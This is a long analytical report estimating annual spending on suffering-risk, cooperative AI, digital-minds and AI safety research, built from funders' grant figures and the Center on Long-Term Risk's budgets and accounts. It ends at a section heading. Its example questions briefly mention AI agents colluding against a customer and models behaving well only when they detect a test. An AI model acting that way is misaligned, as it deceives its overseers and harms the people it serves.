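# Estimating annual spending on suffering-risk, cooperative AI and digital-minds research

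## The three research agendas and what an estimate counts

Suffering-risk research, cooperative AI research and digital-minds research are small fields that study dangers and moral questions connected with advanced artificial intelligence. Private donors and foundations pay for much of the work. No official body publishes a total for any of the three, so anyone estimating annual spending has to combine grant announcements, charity accounts and guesses about staff numbers. Two estimates can differ severalfold just because one totals promised grants and the other totals salaries.

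### The agendas and their funders

A suffering risk (s-risk) is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. Researchers study how such outcomes could come about and what would make them less likely. For example, they ask under what conditions an AI system in a conflict would carry out a threat to cause suffering, and whether its designers could remove those conditions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity, works on this agenda. Its *Transparency* page lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Macroscopic Ventures, Community Foundation Ireland and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its institutional donors.

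Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, and on how such cooperation fails. One example is studying when AI agents negotiating a contract between two firms reach terms that suit both sides, and when they deadlock or collude against the customer. The main specialist funder is the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that also runs a summer school, a contest and a small research team. According to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, nearly all of its income that year came from Macroscopic Ventures.

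Digital-minds research, also called AI welfare or digital sentience research, asks whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, and how people should then treat them. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (Birnbaum, 2026) lists open questions, such as which part of an AI system would carry the moral weight. Candidates include the model as a whole and each piece of hardware that runs it. Eleos AI, the research group Rethink Priorities, and New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program all work in this field. Eleos AI also holds a conference on the subject.

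Macroscopic Ventures has given to that New York programme too, so one nonprofit has funded organisations in all three fields. The entry *Macroscopic Ventures* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, puts its grants at around $30 million in 2025. That sum also covers work to prevent malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, which is outside the three agendas.

People usually compare these three agendas with AI safety, a much larger field that covers work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A typical question in AI safety is how a developer can tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when it detects a test. The field's scope is not clearly defined. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes its own field as contributing to AI safety, whereas Birnbaum treats AI safety as competing with digital-minds research for the same money and people.

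### From promise to expenditure

A commitment is money a funder has promised, often over several years. An award is a grant the funder has approved for a named recipient, whether or not it has paid any of the money. The recipient records income once it has a right to the money, sets out what it plans to spend in a budget, and records what it spent in the year as expenditure.

Full-time equivalent (FTE) measures work instead of money. *Employed in R&D in FTE*, from the United Nations trade and development body (UNCTAD), divides the hours spent on research by the hours people conventionally work in the same period. Two people who each spend half their working time on digital minds therefore count as one FTE, but as two in a headcount. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for research statistics, defines the two measures separately. They can differ widely in a small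 field. Birnbaum reports that about 150 people attended the Eleos conference and that far fewer work on the subject full time.

An invented grant illustrates the differences. In January 2024 a foundation promises an institute $3 million over three years. It immediately approves the first two years in a written offer that assigns $1 million to 2024 and $1 million to 2025, and it approves the last $1 million in 2026. The 2024 instalment arrives a year late, with the 2025 instalment. Meanwhile, the institute hires more slowly than planned and pays its first researchers from reserves. Each researcher costs $200,000 a year.

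| Quantity | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment ($ million) | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Award ($ million) | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recipient's income ($ million) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recipient's budget ($ million) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Recipient's expenditure ($ million) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Cash paid ($ million) | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Full-time equivalents | 2 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Each dollar row totals $3 million, but the figure for 2024 ranges from zero to the full $3 million. A reader who knows only the announcement and divides the total by three would get $1 million for 2024, two and a half times what the institute spent on research that year.

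When a grant is counted also depends on the wording of the offer. The current rulebook for British charities, the Charity Commission's *Accounting and reporting by charities*, applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 1 January 2026. Under it, a recipient that could spend the money whenever it liked would normally record the whole $2 million as income on receiving the written offer. The funder normally records the whole offer as an expense straight away, even if it will pay over several years, so its reported expenditure can include research that nobody has begun. The exception is a grant whose size depends on measured output, such as the number of meals a charity serves. Earlier practice was less uniform. The accountancy firm Crowe (2015) described some charities that booked a multi-year grant in full at the award and others that booked part of it later, and considered both treatments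 acceptable.

Real accounts show the same spread. For 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation reported a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures, of which $3.0 million was that year's installment. It awarded about $0.84 million in new grants, disbursed about $1.31 million and recorded total expenditure of about $2.21 million. An article could report any of these figures as "cooperative AI funding in 2024", though the largest is more than thirteen times the smallest.

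### Counting from the donor's end or the researcher's

A funder-side count adds up what donors say they gave, while a recipient-side count adds up what research organisations say they received or spent. Government statisticians face the same choice. Eurostat's *R & D expenditure by source of funds* (2022) distinguishes source-based reporting, which covers sums paid out, from performer-based reporting, which covers sums received for research.

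The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), a chapter of the *Frascati Manual*, compares spending figures from funders with those from performers. Funders' figures are available sooner, and funders know what they intended the money for. Performers' figures describe the research done more accurately, but they take longer to collect, and performers cannot always link a sum to the funder's purpose. The OECD prefers performers' figures for national totals of research spending. When countries count from budgets, it lets them use outlays, authorisations or obligations, as long as they use the same one throughout.

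For the three agendas, a funder-side count misses donors who publish nothing. It can also lose track of money after the first transfer. The OECD warns that much government research money goes to agencies that pass it on, so the budget may not show who finally uses it, and a careless compiler may count it at both stages. Philanthropic money also passes through intermediaries. Macroscopic Ventures, for example, funds the Cooperative AI Foundation, which in 2024 paid Harvard and the universities of Michigan and Washington, among others. A donor's total also may not be broken down by agenda, as with the $30 million from Macroscopic Ventures.

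Recipient-side counts have different gaps. Independent researchers on stipends publish no accounts, and a university's accounts don't show that a philosopher spent a third of the year on AI consciousness. AI companies don't separately report what they spend on staff who do this research. Even charities with full audited accounts publish them late. The Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees, for example, approved its 2024 accounts at the end of July 2025. Budgets are available earlier, but they show planned spending, not actual spending.

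Figures are for calendar years and in US dollars. Sums in pounds are converted at each year's average exchange rate, taken from the Federal Reserve series *U.S. Dollars to U.K. Pound Sterling Spot Exchange Rate* on FRED: $1.2371 per pound in 2022, $1.2440 in 2023, $1.2781 in 2024 and $1.3192 in 2025. Because the pound rose against the dollar, a charity that spent £1 million every year would appear to increase its spending by 6.6 percent between 2022 and 2025.

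### The neglectedness argument

People make these estimates mainly to decide where to donate or work. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares problems by their scale, neglectedness (how few resources they already receive), solvability and the person's fit for the work. Birnbaum applies the idea of neglectedness to digital minds, guessing that the field has fewer than 50 full-time workers and funding "in the low millions", compared with a few thousand researchers and a few hundred million dollars for AI safety.

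Spelled out, the argument for giving to such a field has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Donors spend little on it.
2. The first dollars in a field do more good than later ones.
3. Good projects in the field are waiting for money.
4. So an extra dollar does unusual good there.

A quantitative version of the framework splits the value of an extra dollar into factors that cancel when multiplied:

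good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The factors stand for scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. An extra $1 million enlarges a field that receives $2 million a year by 50 percent and one that receives $200 million by 0.5 percent, so neglectedness favours the smaller field by a hundred to one. That advantage carries through to the product of the three factors only if the fields are about equal in scale and solvability. Equal solvability means that a 1 percent increase in resources solves the same share of either problem, however much money the field already receives. That is a strong assumption about how research progresses, and most of the dispute is about it.

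Whether donors spend "little" depends partly on the definitions above. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, raises a deeper objection. People measure the resources already invested because these are easy to measure, but donors need to know how much the next contribution would add, and Oesterheld argues that this is difficult to infer from past investment. One year's total may also mislead about a problem that will last for decades. Birnbaum has the impression that attention and funding for digital minds are already rising, partly because the field has status or will probably gain it, and notes that capable AI systems might later do the same research faster and better.

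The argument that early dollars are especially valuable depends on diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours compares this to picking the low-hanging fruit first, after which each piece takes more effort. Critics object that a very small field may not have reached that stage. Oesterheld, quoted in a comment on the essay *A cause can be too neglected*, suggests that many interventions begin with increasing returns because people are still learning, specialising and building up to an efficient size. A lone researcher with no colleagues to check the work may achieve less than a tenth of what a group of ten would. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* criticises the same assumptions of diminishing returns and low-hanging fruit, in defence of attempts to change large institutions. Defenders of the assumptions answer that problems differ enormously in difficulty, so a field with many separate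 problems will tend to solve the easy ones first. Both sides can be right, because returns can increase at first and diminish later, and a spending total does not show which stage a field has reached.

The usual objection to counting projects that are waiting for money is that the shortage may be of people or ideas instead. An EA Forum entry on "room for more funding" (how much more an organisation could use well) separates groups that lack money from groups that lack talent. The evidence from these fields is mixed. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation received a little more than 350 grant applications and funded three, with two more awaiting revision. It ended the year with about $3.5 million in reserve, against a minimum target of roughly $0.2 million, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the rejections. Its doctoral fellowship, by contrast, gave full funding to only eight applicants,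 although the foundation judged 30 percent of the 150 applications (about 45) relevant and of high quality. The Center on Long-Term Risk cut its 2023 budget well below that of 2022 because it had raised too little money.

A donor may accept all the premises and still doubt the conclusion, because a small, young and underfunded field may offer few ways to make progress. Birnbaum raises this doubt about digital minds. Without reliable indicators of consciousness, or a good understanding of which states would be pleasant or unpleasant for a model, it is hard to say which interventions would help. Other well-informed donors with similar goals may also have considered the field and decided not to fund it, in which case low spending is some evidence that the opportunities are poor. This concern is weaker if those donors never considered the field, or if they care much less about AI systems or the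 far future than the donor now deciding.

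## Estimates of total AI safety funding

Birnbaum compared digital-minds research with an AI safety field that receives a few hundred million dollars a year. That figure fits 2024 and 2025, but it is several times too high for 2019 and probably too low for 2026. Published totals differ partly because the field has grown so fast and partly because compilers disagree about what belongs in it and when to count a grant.

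### The first counts

The earliest detailed estimate is the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). It put annual spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. It counted only organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) from machine superintelligence. It excluded computer scientists who worked on verification or control for other reasons, and everyone in near-term AI policy. In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did nearly all the work. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes.

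This estimate added up recipients' budgets. Where an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, the author estimated that share from its list of projects. For companies, the author asked researchers how much of their time went to safety and multiplied the answer by $300,000 per person per year, a rough allowance for salary, overheads and computing.

The author also tried to count money in the year the work took place. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, had awarded a batch of grants in 2015, and the study assumed that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. In March 2017, a month after the study appeared, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted OpenAI $30 million. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), an independent record of the field's grants, papers and new organisations, puts this one donor's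 technical-safety giving for 2017 at $43.2 million, about four times what the earlier study expected the whole field to spend.

Even careful expenditure figures can be a poor measure of how much research is done. Several researchers had just moved from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and in the Centre for Effective Altruism's model such a move could raise a researcher's cost about tenfold. Some of the growth in spending in 2016 therefore came from higher pay for the same people.

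Later compilers have mostly used data from donors, which are easier to find. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) adds up grants from funders in the effective altruism movement. Jacco also considered using charities' own figures, but found them much harder to obtain than expected.

### Grant databases and the 2024 total

The standard reference for 2024 is Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025. It lists earlier estimates, including one of about $40 million for 2019 that 80,000 Hours drew from Open Philanthropy's grant database. McAleese extended that method to several funders. The overview covers research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and omits work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market. McAleese also removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker,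 to avoid counting the same money twice.

| Funder | 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 |
| AI Safety Fund (an industry initiative) | 3.0 |
| Manifund | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **111.2** |

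The total includes $10 million of government money from the National Science Foundation and about $13 million from AI companies or their industry body, so it is not all philanthropic funding, though articles may call it that. Without the foundation's money, the total is $101 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the foundation's $20 million programme for 2023 and 2024, so a few million dollars may still be counted twice across the two years.

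A reader of the overview had earlier projected $189 million for 2024, which is $78 million more than McAleese's estimate. Most of the difference arises because the reader included $30 million for safety work inside AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce, neither of which is in McAleese's table. Another $25 million of the difference comes from the Future of Life Institute, which had received a huge cryptocurrency donation. The reader assumed it would give away $30 million in 2024, and McAleese later put the figure at $5 million.

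McAleese's largest row, $63.6 million for Coefficient Giving, now looks much too small as a measure of what the donor committed. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other support for people entering the field). Substituting this figure, which is 2.6 times McAleese's, raises the total to about $216 million. The donor's figure has a wider scope and can include grants missing from the public database. Neither figure shows how much the recipients spent in 2024.

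### What funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026

Manifund, a platform on which donors fund public project proposals, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they may give in 2026 in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as updated on 1 November. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and directs most of its money through recommendations to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons run rounds in which evaluators recommend how to divide several donors' money. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation. Manifund gives no totals, so the last row adds up the columns.

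| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected for 2026 ($ million) | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Staff member's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from $130 million of grants in preparation |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Stated maximum for all its causes |
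| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants to 1 November, extrapolated |
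| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | €50 million pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations to 1 November, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 | Its predecessor's remaining money |
| **Sum of the rows** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 sum and 54 percent of the 2026 sum, so an error in its row matters more than errors in most of the other rows combined. The two blank entries make the 2025 sum slightly too low. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, deployed over $30 million in its first 18 months, probably some of it in 2025.

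### Testing the sums

The rows overlap. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund. A donor advised by both Coefficient Giving and Longview could also appear in both rows. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million that year, across all causes, from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of its main funders. Even so, overlap cannot shrink the total very much. Removing Longview, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Manifund entirely would lower the 2025 sum from $566 million to $485 million.

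For 2026 the connections are closer. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main funders, is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and contributing to Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot with a three-year grant of $25.6 million. Even if all of Moskovitz's contribution to the round, and every dollar in the rows for Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, were also counted elsewhere in the table, removing the duplicates would lower the total by only $97 million, or 5 percent. Manifund is probably right that double counting does not change the broad picture.

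The row showing $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving is about right as a forecast of AI commitments, although Manifund describes the money as being for catastrophic risks, which also include pandemics. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to its AI portfolio alone in 2026, and counts more than $150 million of biosecurity grants separately.

The figure is still too high as a measure of one year's work because it includes large multi-year grants. The research group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, will receive more than $70 million over two. Spread evenly, those two grants would add about $58 million a year, but a count of commitments can put all $138 million into 2026.

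For 2025, Manifund combined two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, $324 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Some of the $85 million may have nothing to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's own 2025 figure for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding is $351 million, and using it instead lowers the sum of the rows to $508 million. The lists also change after the year ends. In two weeks of autumn 2026, the general fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving had redated or reclassified some grants.

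Other rows include smaller amounts for work outside AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 89 recommended organisations by their websites' descriptions and assigned 86 percent of the money to AI, so about $5 million in that fund's row went to other causes. Macroscopic Ventures' ceiling of $100 million for 2026 includes animal welfare. Its row also includes money for cooperative AI and digital minds, so comparing funding for those agendas with funding for "AI safety" counts some of the same money on both sides.

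Manifund lowered its forecast of Longview's 2026 funding from $350 million in the summer to $200 million by November. It got the first figure by doubling the increase in the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The second figure is the target in Longview's hiring materials. Because the two forecasts rely on different sources, the drop is weak evidence that Longview is giving less. If the increase on the website measures money moved during 2026, Longview had moved $177 million by June, which is close to the lower forecast for the whole year.

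Meanwhile, the forecast for the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $30 million to $64 million, the forecast for Lightcone Commons rose from $20 million to $45 million, and Manifund added Astralis and the GTR fund. Other changes offset these increases, so the sum of the forecasts was close to $1.8 billion in both versions, but this stability is not evidence that the total is accurate.

Only a fifth of the 2026 sum appeared in public records by 1 November. Coefficient Giving's two lists showed $287 million for the year so far, and the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund came to $63 million. BlueDot, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund add about $17 million, bringing the total to about $367 million. Public lists lag behind decisions. Coefficient Giving reported committing $352 million in August alone, more than its lists showed for the first ten months. The OpenAI Foundation's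 $250 million is much less certain. The foundation had published no list of grants from its AI resilience programme, which also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. Without the foundation's $250 million, the sum for 2026 is $1.6 billion.

### Cumulative databases

In August 2026 Manifund also launched Trace, a public database of grants. *Announcing Trace*, the launch post, listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. By 1 November the total had reached $3.5 billion. The compilers were still adding sources and correcting records, so the $700 million increase does not necessarily reflect donations made in those months.

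Manifund gathers the data for Trace from funders' websites, American tax filings, recipients' disclosures and older grant databases. It fills gaps with its own estimates, marked as estimates, and AI software assigns most of the cause labels. Trace also contains some grants for animal welfare and other causes because its sources included them.

Trace is useful for checking single grants, but it is not independent of the bulletin, because the same organisation compiles both from many of the same sources. Their figures can still differ. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, the estimate in Trace is $25 million, while the figure in the bulletin is $40 million. Named grants account for only 9 percent of the fund's all-time total in Trace.

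*A genealogy of AI safety* uses stricter criteria, requiring a primary source for each entry and including only itemised grants in its main total. That total is $764 million from 2005 to June 2026, of which about $335 million falls in 2024 or later. Manifund's rows for 2025 alone add up to much more than $335 million, even though the genealogy also counts government funding.

The choice of counting rule alone can explain a large gap between estimates. The genealogy puts Open Philanthropy's funding at $177 million when it adds up individual grants, but at about $305 million when it uses the donor's annual totals. It counts venture capital for safety startups ($268 million) separately, because investors expect a return. It also separates pledges, since pledged money may never be paid out. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022 and had paid out $18.7 million in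 named AI safety grants by the time its parent company collapsed.

### Government money and donated computing

Manifund's table covers private funders. The largest government sum in the genealogy is about $159 million over several years for the UK AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it. The institute tests advanced AI models and studies how to reduce their risks. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, is second with $74 million, and Canada's AI safety institute is third with $36.5 million. The American, Australian and EU bodies listed have $20 million or less each.

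Annual figures are harder to find, but Britain publishes one. DSIT (2026), the British science and technology ministry, planned £60 million of research and development at the institute for the 2026–27 financial year, £9 million less than in 2025–26. The 2025–26 budget was therefore £69 million, or about $91 million at the 2025 exchange rate. Civil Service World's June 2025 *Spending Review* report gives a longer-term allocation of £240 million for the institute, which is also £60 million a year if spread over four years.

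Adding $91 million would raise the 2025 sum of $566 million by 16 percent. The financial year runs from April to March, so a quarter of the money is for early 2026, and some of it may go to grants that private funders also report. The institute's Alignment Project, for instance, is a pooled fund of over £27 million with contributions from Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic and OpenAI.

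Philanthropic funding exceeded government funding in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in that year alone, while all the government sums in the genealogy, across every year and country, total $339 million. According to the genealogy, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may be true of its itemised grants, which include large public programmes entered at their full value.

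Ordinary academic research is even harder to include. McAleese modelled how much universities contribute from sources outside the effective altruism movement and got a range of $220,000 to $64 million a year. The lower figure counts only academics within the movement, and the upper one also includes academics outside it. McAleese settled on about $1 million a year in addition to the National Science Foundation's programme. A broader definition of relevant research would give a far higher number, since universities do a lot of work on making AI systems robust and transparent.

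Some support is given in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, less than 3 percent of the sum expected for 2026. Supplying the computing may cost NVIDIA much less than a university would pay for it. Estimating actual spending would also require knowing how much of the computing researchers used. The commitment does not affect the totals for 2024 or 2025.

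### A low and a high total for 2024 and 2025

A low total can include only private grants, nearly all of them itemised publicly by funders. For 2024, it covers the funding in McAleese's table, excluding the National Science Foundation. For 2025, it covers the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, the 86 percent of Survival and Flourishing Fund money that went to AI, and $29 million from Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, Manifund, the industry's AI Safety Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

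A high estimate of the total adds government funding to the largest annual figure for each funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now reports $41 million for 2024 across all causes, three times McAleese's AI safety figure. Longview gave more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, so its 2024 figure was at most about $30 million. Government funding for 2024 includes $20 million from American bodies and $64 million for Britain, assuming the £100 million announced for the taskforce in April 2023 lasted two years. The British figure is the weakest in the table because the announcement gave no clear period. The reader who projected $189 million counted much less of this money per year.

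| $ million | 2024 low | 2024 high | 2025 low | 2025 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 64 | 168 | 324 | 409 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13 | 41 | 30 | 35 |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | 30 | – | 60 |
| Macroscopic Ventures and Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | – | – | 45 |
| Other private funders | 24 | 24 | 29 | 29 |
| Governments | – | 84 | – | 91 |
| **Total** | **101** | **347** | **383** | **669** |

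Actual spending could exceed the high totals, which leave out safety teams inside AI companies and unpublished grants beyond those in Coefficient Giving's own 2024 figure. They also leave out the programmes of ARIA, Canada, Australia and the EU, for which the genealogy lists a combined $140 million but no annual figures. Spread over five years, that would add $28 million a year.

A stricter definition of AI safety can give a total below even the low estimates. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts its model of future funding from $220 million of "strict AI safety" money in 2025. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, reported more than that on its own, so the paper's definition must exclude much of what Coefficient Giving calls AI safety.

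Coefficient Giving's own series, which uses the same description in both years, roughly doubles from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. The low totals almost quadruple, but they are a poor measure of growth because McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy covers only research on risks from advanced AI, whereas the 2025 figure covers an entire fund.

The choice of estimate for total funding greatly affects how neglected a small agenda appears. A field that received $10 million would have had between 3 and 10 percent of AI safety funding in 2024, and between 1.5 and 2.6 percent in 2025.

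## Spending on suffering-risk research

Suffering-risk research costs far less than $10 million a year. The two organisations that publish figures spent roughly $2.6 million to $3.3 million in 2024, and probably $1.8 million to $2.3 million in 2025. More than 90% of that money went through one charity, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), so the estimate depends mostly on how one reads its budgets and accounts. The figures count all of CLR's work as suffering-risk research, although some of its projects could also count as cooperative AI or general AI safety.

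### CLR's budgets

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* lists planned income of £2.06 million and expenses of £1.98 million for 2023. The expenses include £150,000 for the CLR Fund, which makes grants to researchers outside the organisation.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave two figures for its planned 2024 spending, £2.26 million in a "median" column and £2.97 million in a "budgeted" column, without defining either term. In the budgeted column, CLR would raise £700,000 more and spend £706,000 more than in the median column. Staff and computing account for three-quarters of the extra spending, while office costs are the same in both. The median column therefore looks like a forecast, and the budgeted column like a limit that CLR would approach only if it hired quickly and raised the money.

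The Center on Long-Term Risk's reserves policy fits this reading. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) sets a minimum cash reserve of three months' costs, or £532,000, which implies £2.13 million a year, and a longer-term target of twelve months' costs, or £2.82 million. These annual figures are within about 1 percent of the median and budgeted columns, respectively, after excluding a line labelled "Depreciation (ignore)" from each column.

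Depreciation spreads the cost of a purchase over the years in which the owner uses it. CLR spent about £560,000 improving its London office, nearly all of it before 2023, and then charged part of that sum to each later year without paying out any more money. A multi-year spending total that includes both the purchase and the depreciation would count the building work twice. The depreciation line is labelled as one to ignore, but both 2024 totals include it, at about £157,500.

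A fuller version of the 2024 budget gives lower totals, £2.17 million and £2.87 million. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) explains that this version covers only the British charity. The simpler version also includes the £91,000 to £95,000 that the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) expected to spend on CLR's behalf. EAF, a Swiss charity, ran CLR as a project until the end of 2021. It also collected donations for CLR and passed them on, so adding its grants to CLR's expenditure would double-count that money.

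The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget* lists planned income of £1.97 million and planned expenses of £1.50 million, excluding depreciation. For the British charity alone, with depreciation excluded from both years, expenses are cut by 26 percent from 2024. Comparing the £1.50 million with the £2.26 million for 2024 suggests a larger cut of 34 percent, but those two figures are not on the same basis.

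### Budgets against accounts

CLR's audited accounts put total expenditure at £2.01 million in 2023 and £2.36 million in 2024. The Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* gives the same totals, along with £1.72 million for 2022. The 2022 figure comes from CLR's first accounts, which run from July 2021 to December 2022, so it is not strictly a calendar-year figure. The Commission's figures end with 2024, so only a budget is available for 2025.

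The next table compares plans with results for the British charity. Running costs are total expenditure minus depreciation and CLR Fund grants. Office costs include rent, energy, cleaning and maintenance.

| £ thousand, rounded | Total | Depreciation | CLR Fund grants | Running costs | Staff (within running costs) | Office (within running costs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 budget | 1,977 | 158 | 150 | 1,669 | 809 | 475 |
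| 2023 actual | 2,008 | 291 | 32 | 1,686 | 937 | 441 |
| 2024 median | 2,173 | 158 | – | 2,015 | 1,191 | 307 |
| 2024 budgeted | 2,875 | 158 | – | 2,717 | 1,624 | 307 |
| 2024 actual | 2,356 | 282 | 137 | 1,936 | 857 | 717 |
| 2025 budget | 1,496 | not in total | – | 1,496 | 836 | 148 |

CLR's running costs in 2023 came within 1 percent of the budget. Depreciation was much higher than planned because CLR had given notice on its office and had to write off the improvements by the end of 2024, when the lease would end. The CLR Fund gave out far less than planned, which roughly offset the extra depreciation.

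In 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) running costs were 4 percent below its median plan and 29 percent below its budgeted plan. The 4 percent gap understates how far off the median plan was, because CLR spent 28 percent less on staff than planned and more than twice as much on its offices. CLR moved offices that year. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) includes £602,000 for rent and maintenance and another £115,000 for dilapidations, the repairs a tenant owes on leaving a building.

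CLR's total expenditure rose by 17 percent between 2023 and 2024, while staff costs fell by 9 percent. Excluding office costs, running costs were almost flat, at £1.24 million in 2023 and £1.22 million in 2024. The 2025 budget raises them to £1.35 million, even though the total drops sharply. Running costs without office costs are a better guide than total expenditure to how much research CLR pays for.

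CLR's income fell 24 percent, from £3.04 million in 2023 to £2.31 million in 2024, while its expenditure rose. A count based on income would therefore show the field shrinking that year instead of growing.

### The 2023 shortfall

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began 2023 short of money. In its fundraising appeal for that year, it told donors that it had cut its original budget by 30 percent and that staff had taken voluntary pay cuts. With these and other savings, its reserves would cover six months of costs. CLR asked for $750,000 to extend its reserves to nine months, $2.17 million to extend them to twelve and reverse some of the cuts, or $3.18 million to extend them to fifteen and hire a few more people.

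The Center on Long-Term Risk cut its budget for gross salaries from £1.07 million in 2022 to £718,000 in 2023. It also cut planned spending on research contractors from £51,000 to nothing, and on employer pension contributions from £80,000 to £6,000. Some of the reduction was lower pay for the same work, so research probably fell by less than the budget did.

CLR had also planned to expand its work on building a community of s-risk researchers, but warned that it would have to scale back those plans without more capacity. It would run two fellowships and a retreat only if resources allowed. Both fellowships went ahead, with 24 people on the introductory course and 10 on the summer research programme. The trustees list no retreat among the year's activities, and CLR spent £4,300 on events, compared with £61,600 in the first accounting period.

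So a lack of money limited the work for at least part of the year, but total income for 2023 was 48 percent above budget, and CLR finished the year with a surplus of £1.04 million. Much of the surplus was presumably deliberate, since the appeal had asked donors to help rebuild reserves. Staff costs were 16 percent over budget, which suggests that CLR reversed some of the cuts once the money arrived.

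In 2024, something other than money seems to have limited CLR's spending. It started the year with enough cash for about eight months of its larger budget, but spent much less on staff than either of its plans had allowed. The trustees attribute the reduction in community-building late that year to changes of leadership and strategy and to the end of temporary contracts. A donation in early 2023 probably paid for work that would otherwise have been delayed or not done, but the same donation in early 2024 might have gone unspent for some time.

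In late 2025 CLR was raising money again, seeking $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget and keep twelve months of reserves (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). It wanted to hire one to three empirical researchers, another researcher to study when interventions against s-risks are safe to use, and a community coordinator. Because CLR was seeking to expand from a fairly secure position, this request is weaker evidence of unfunded work than the 2023 pay cuts.

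### The CLR Fund

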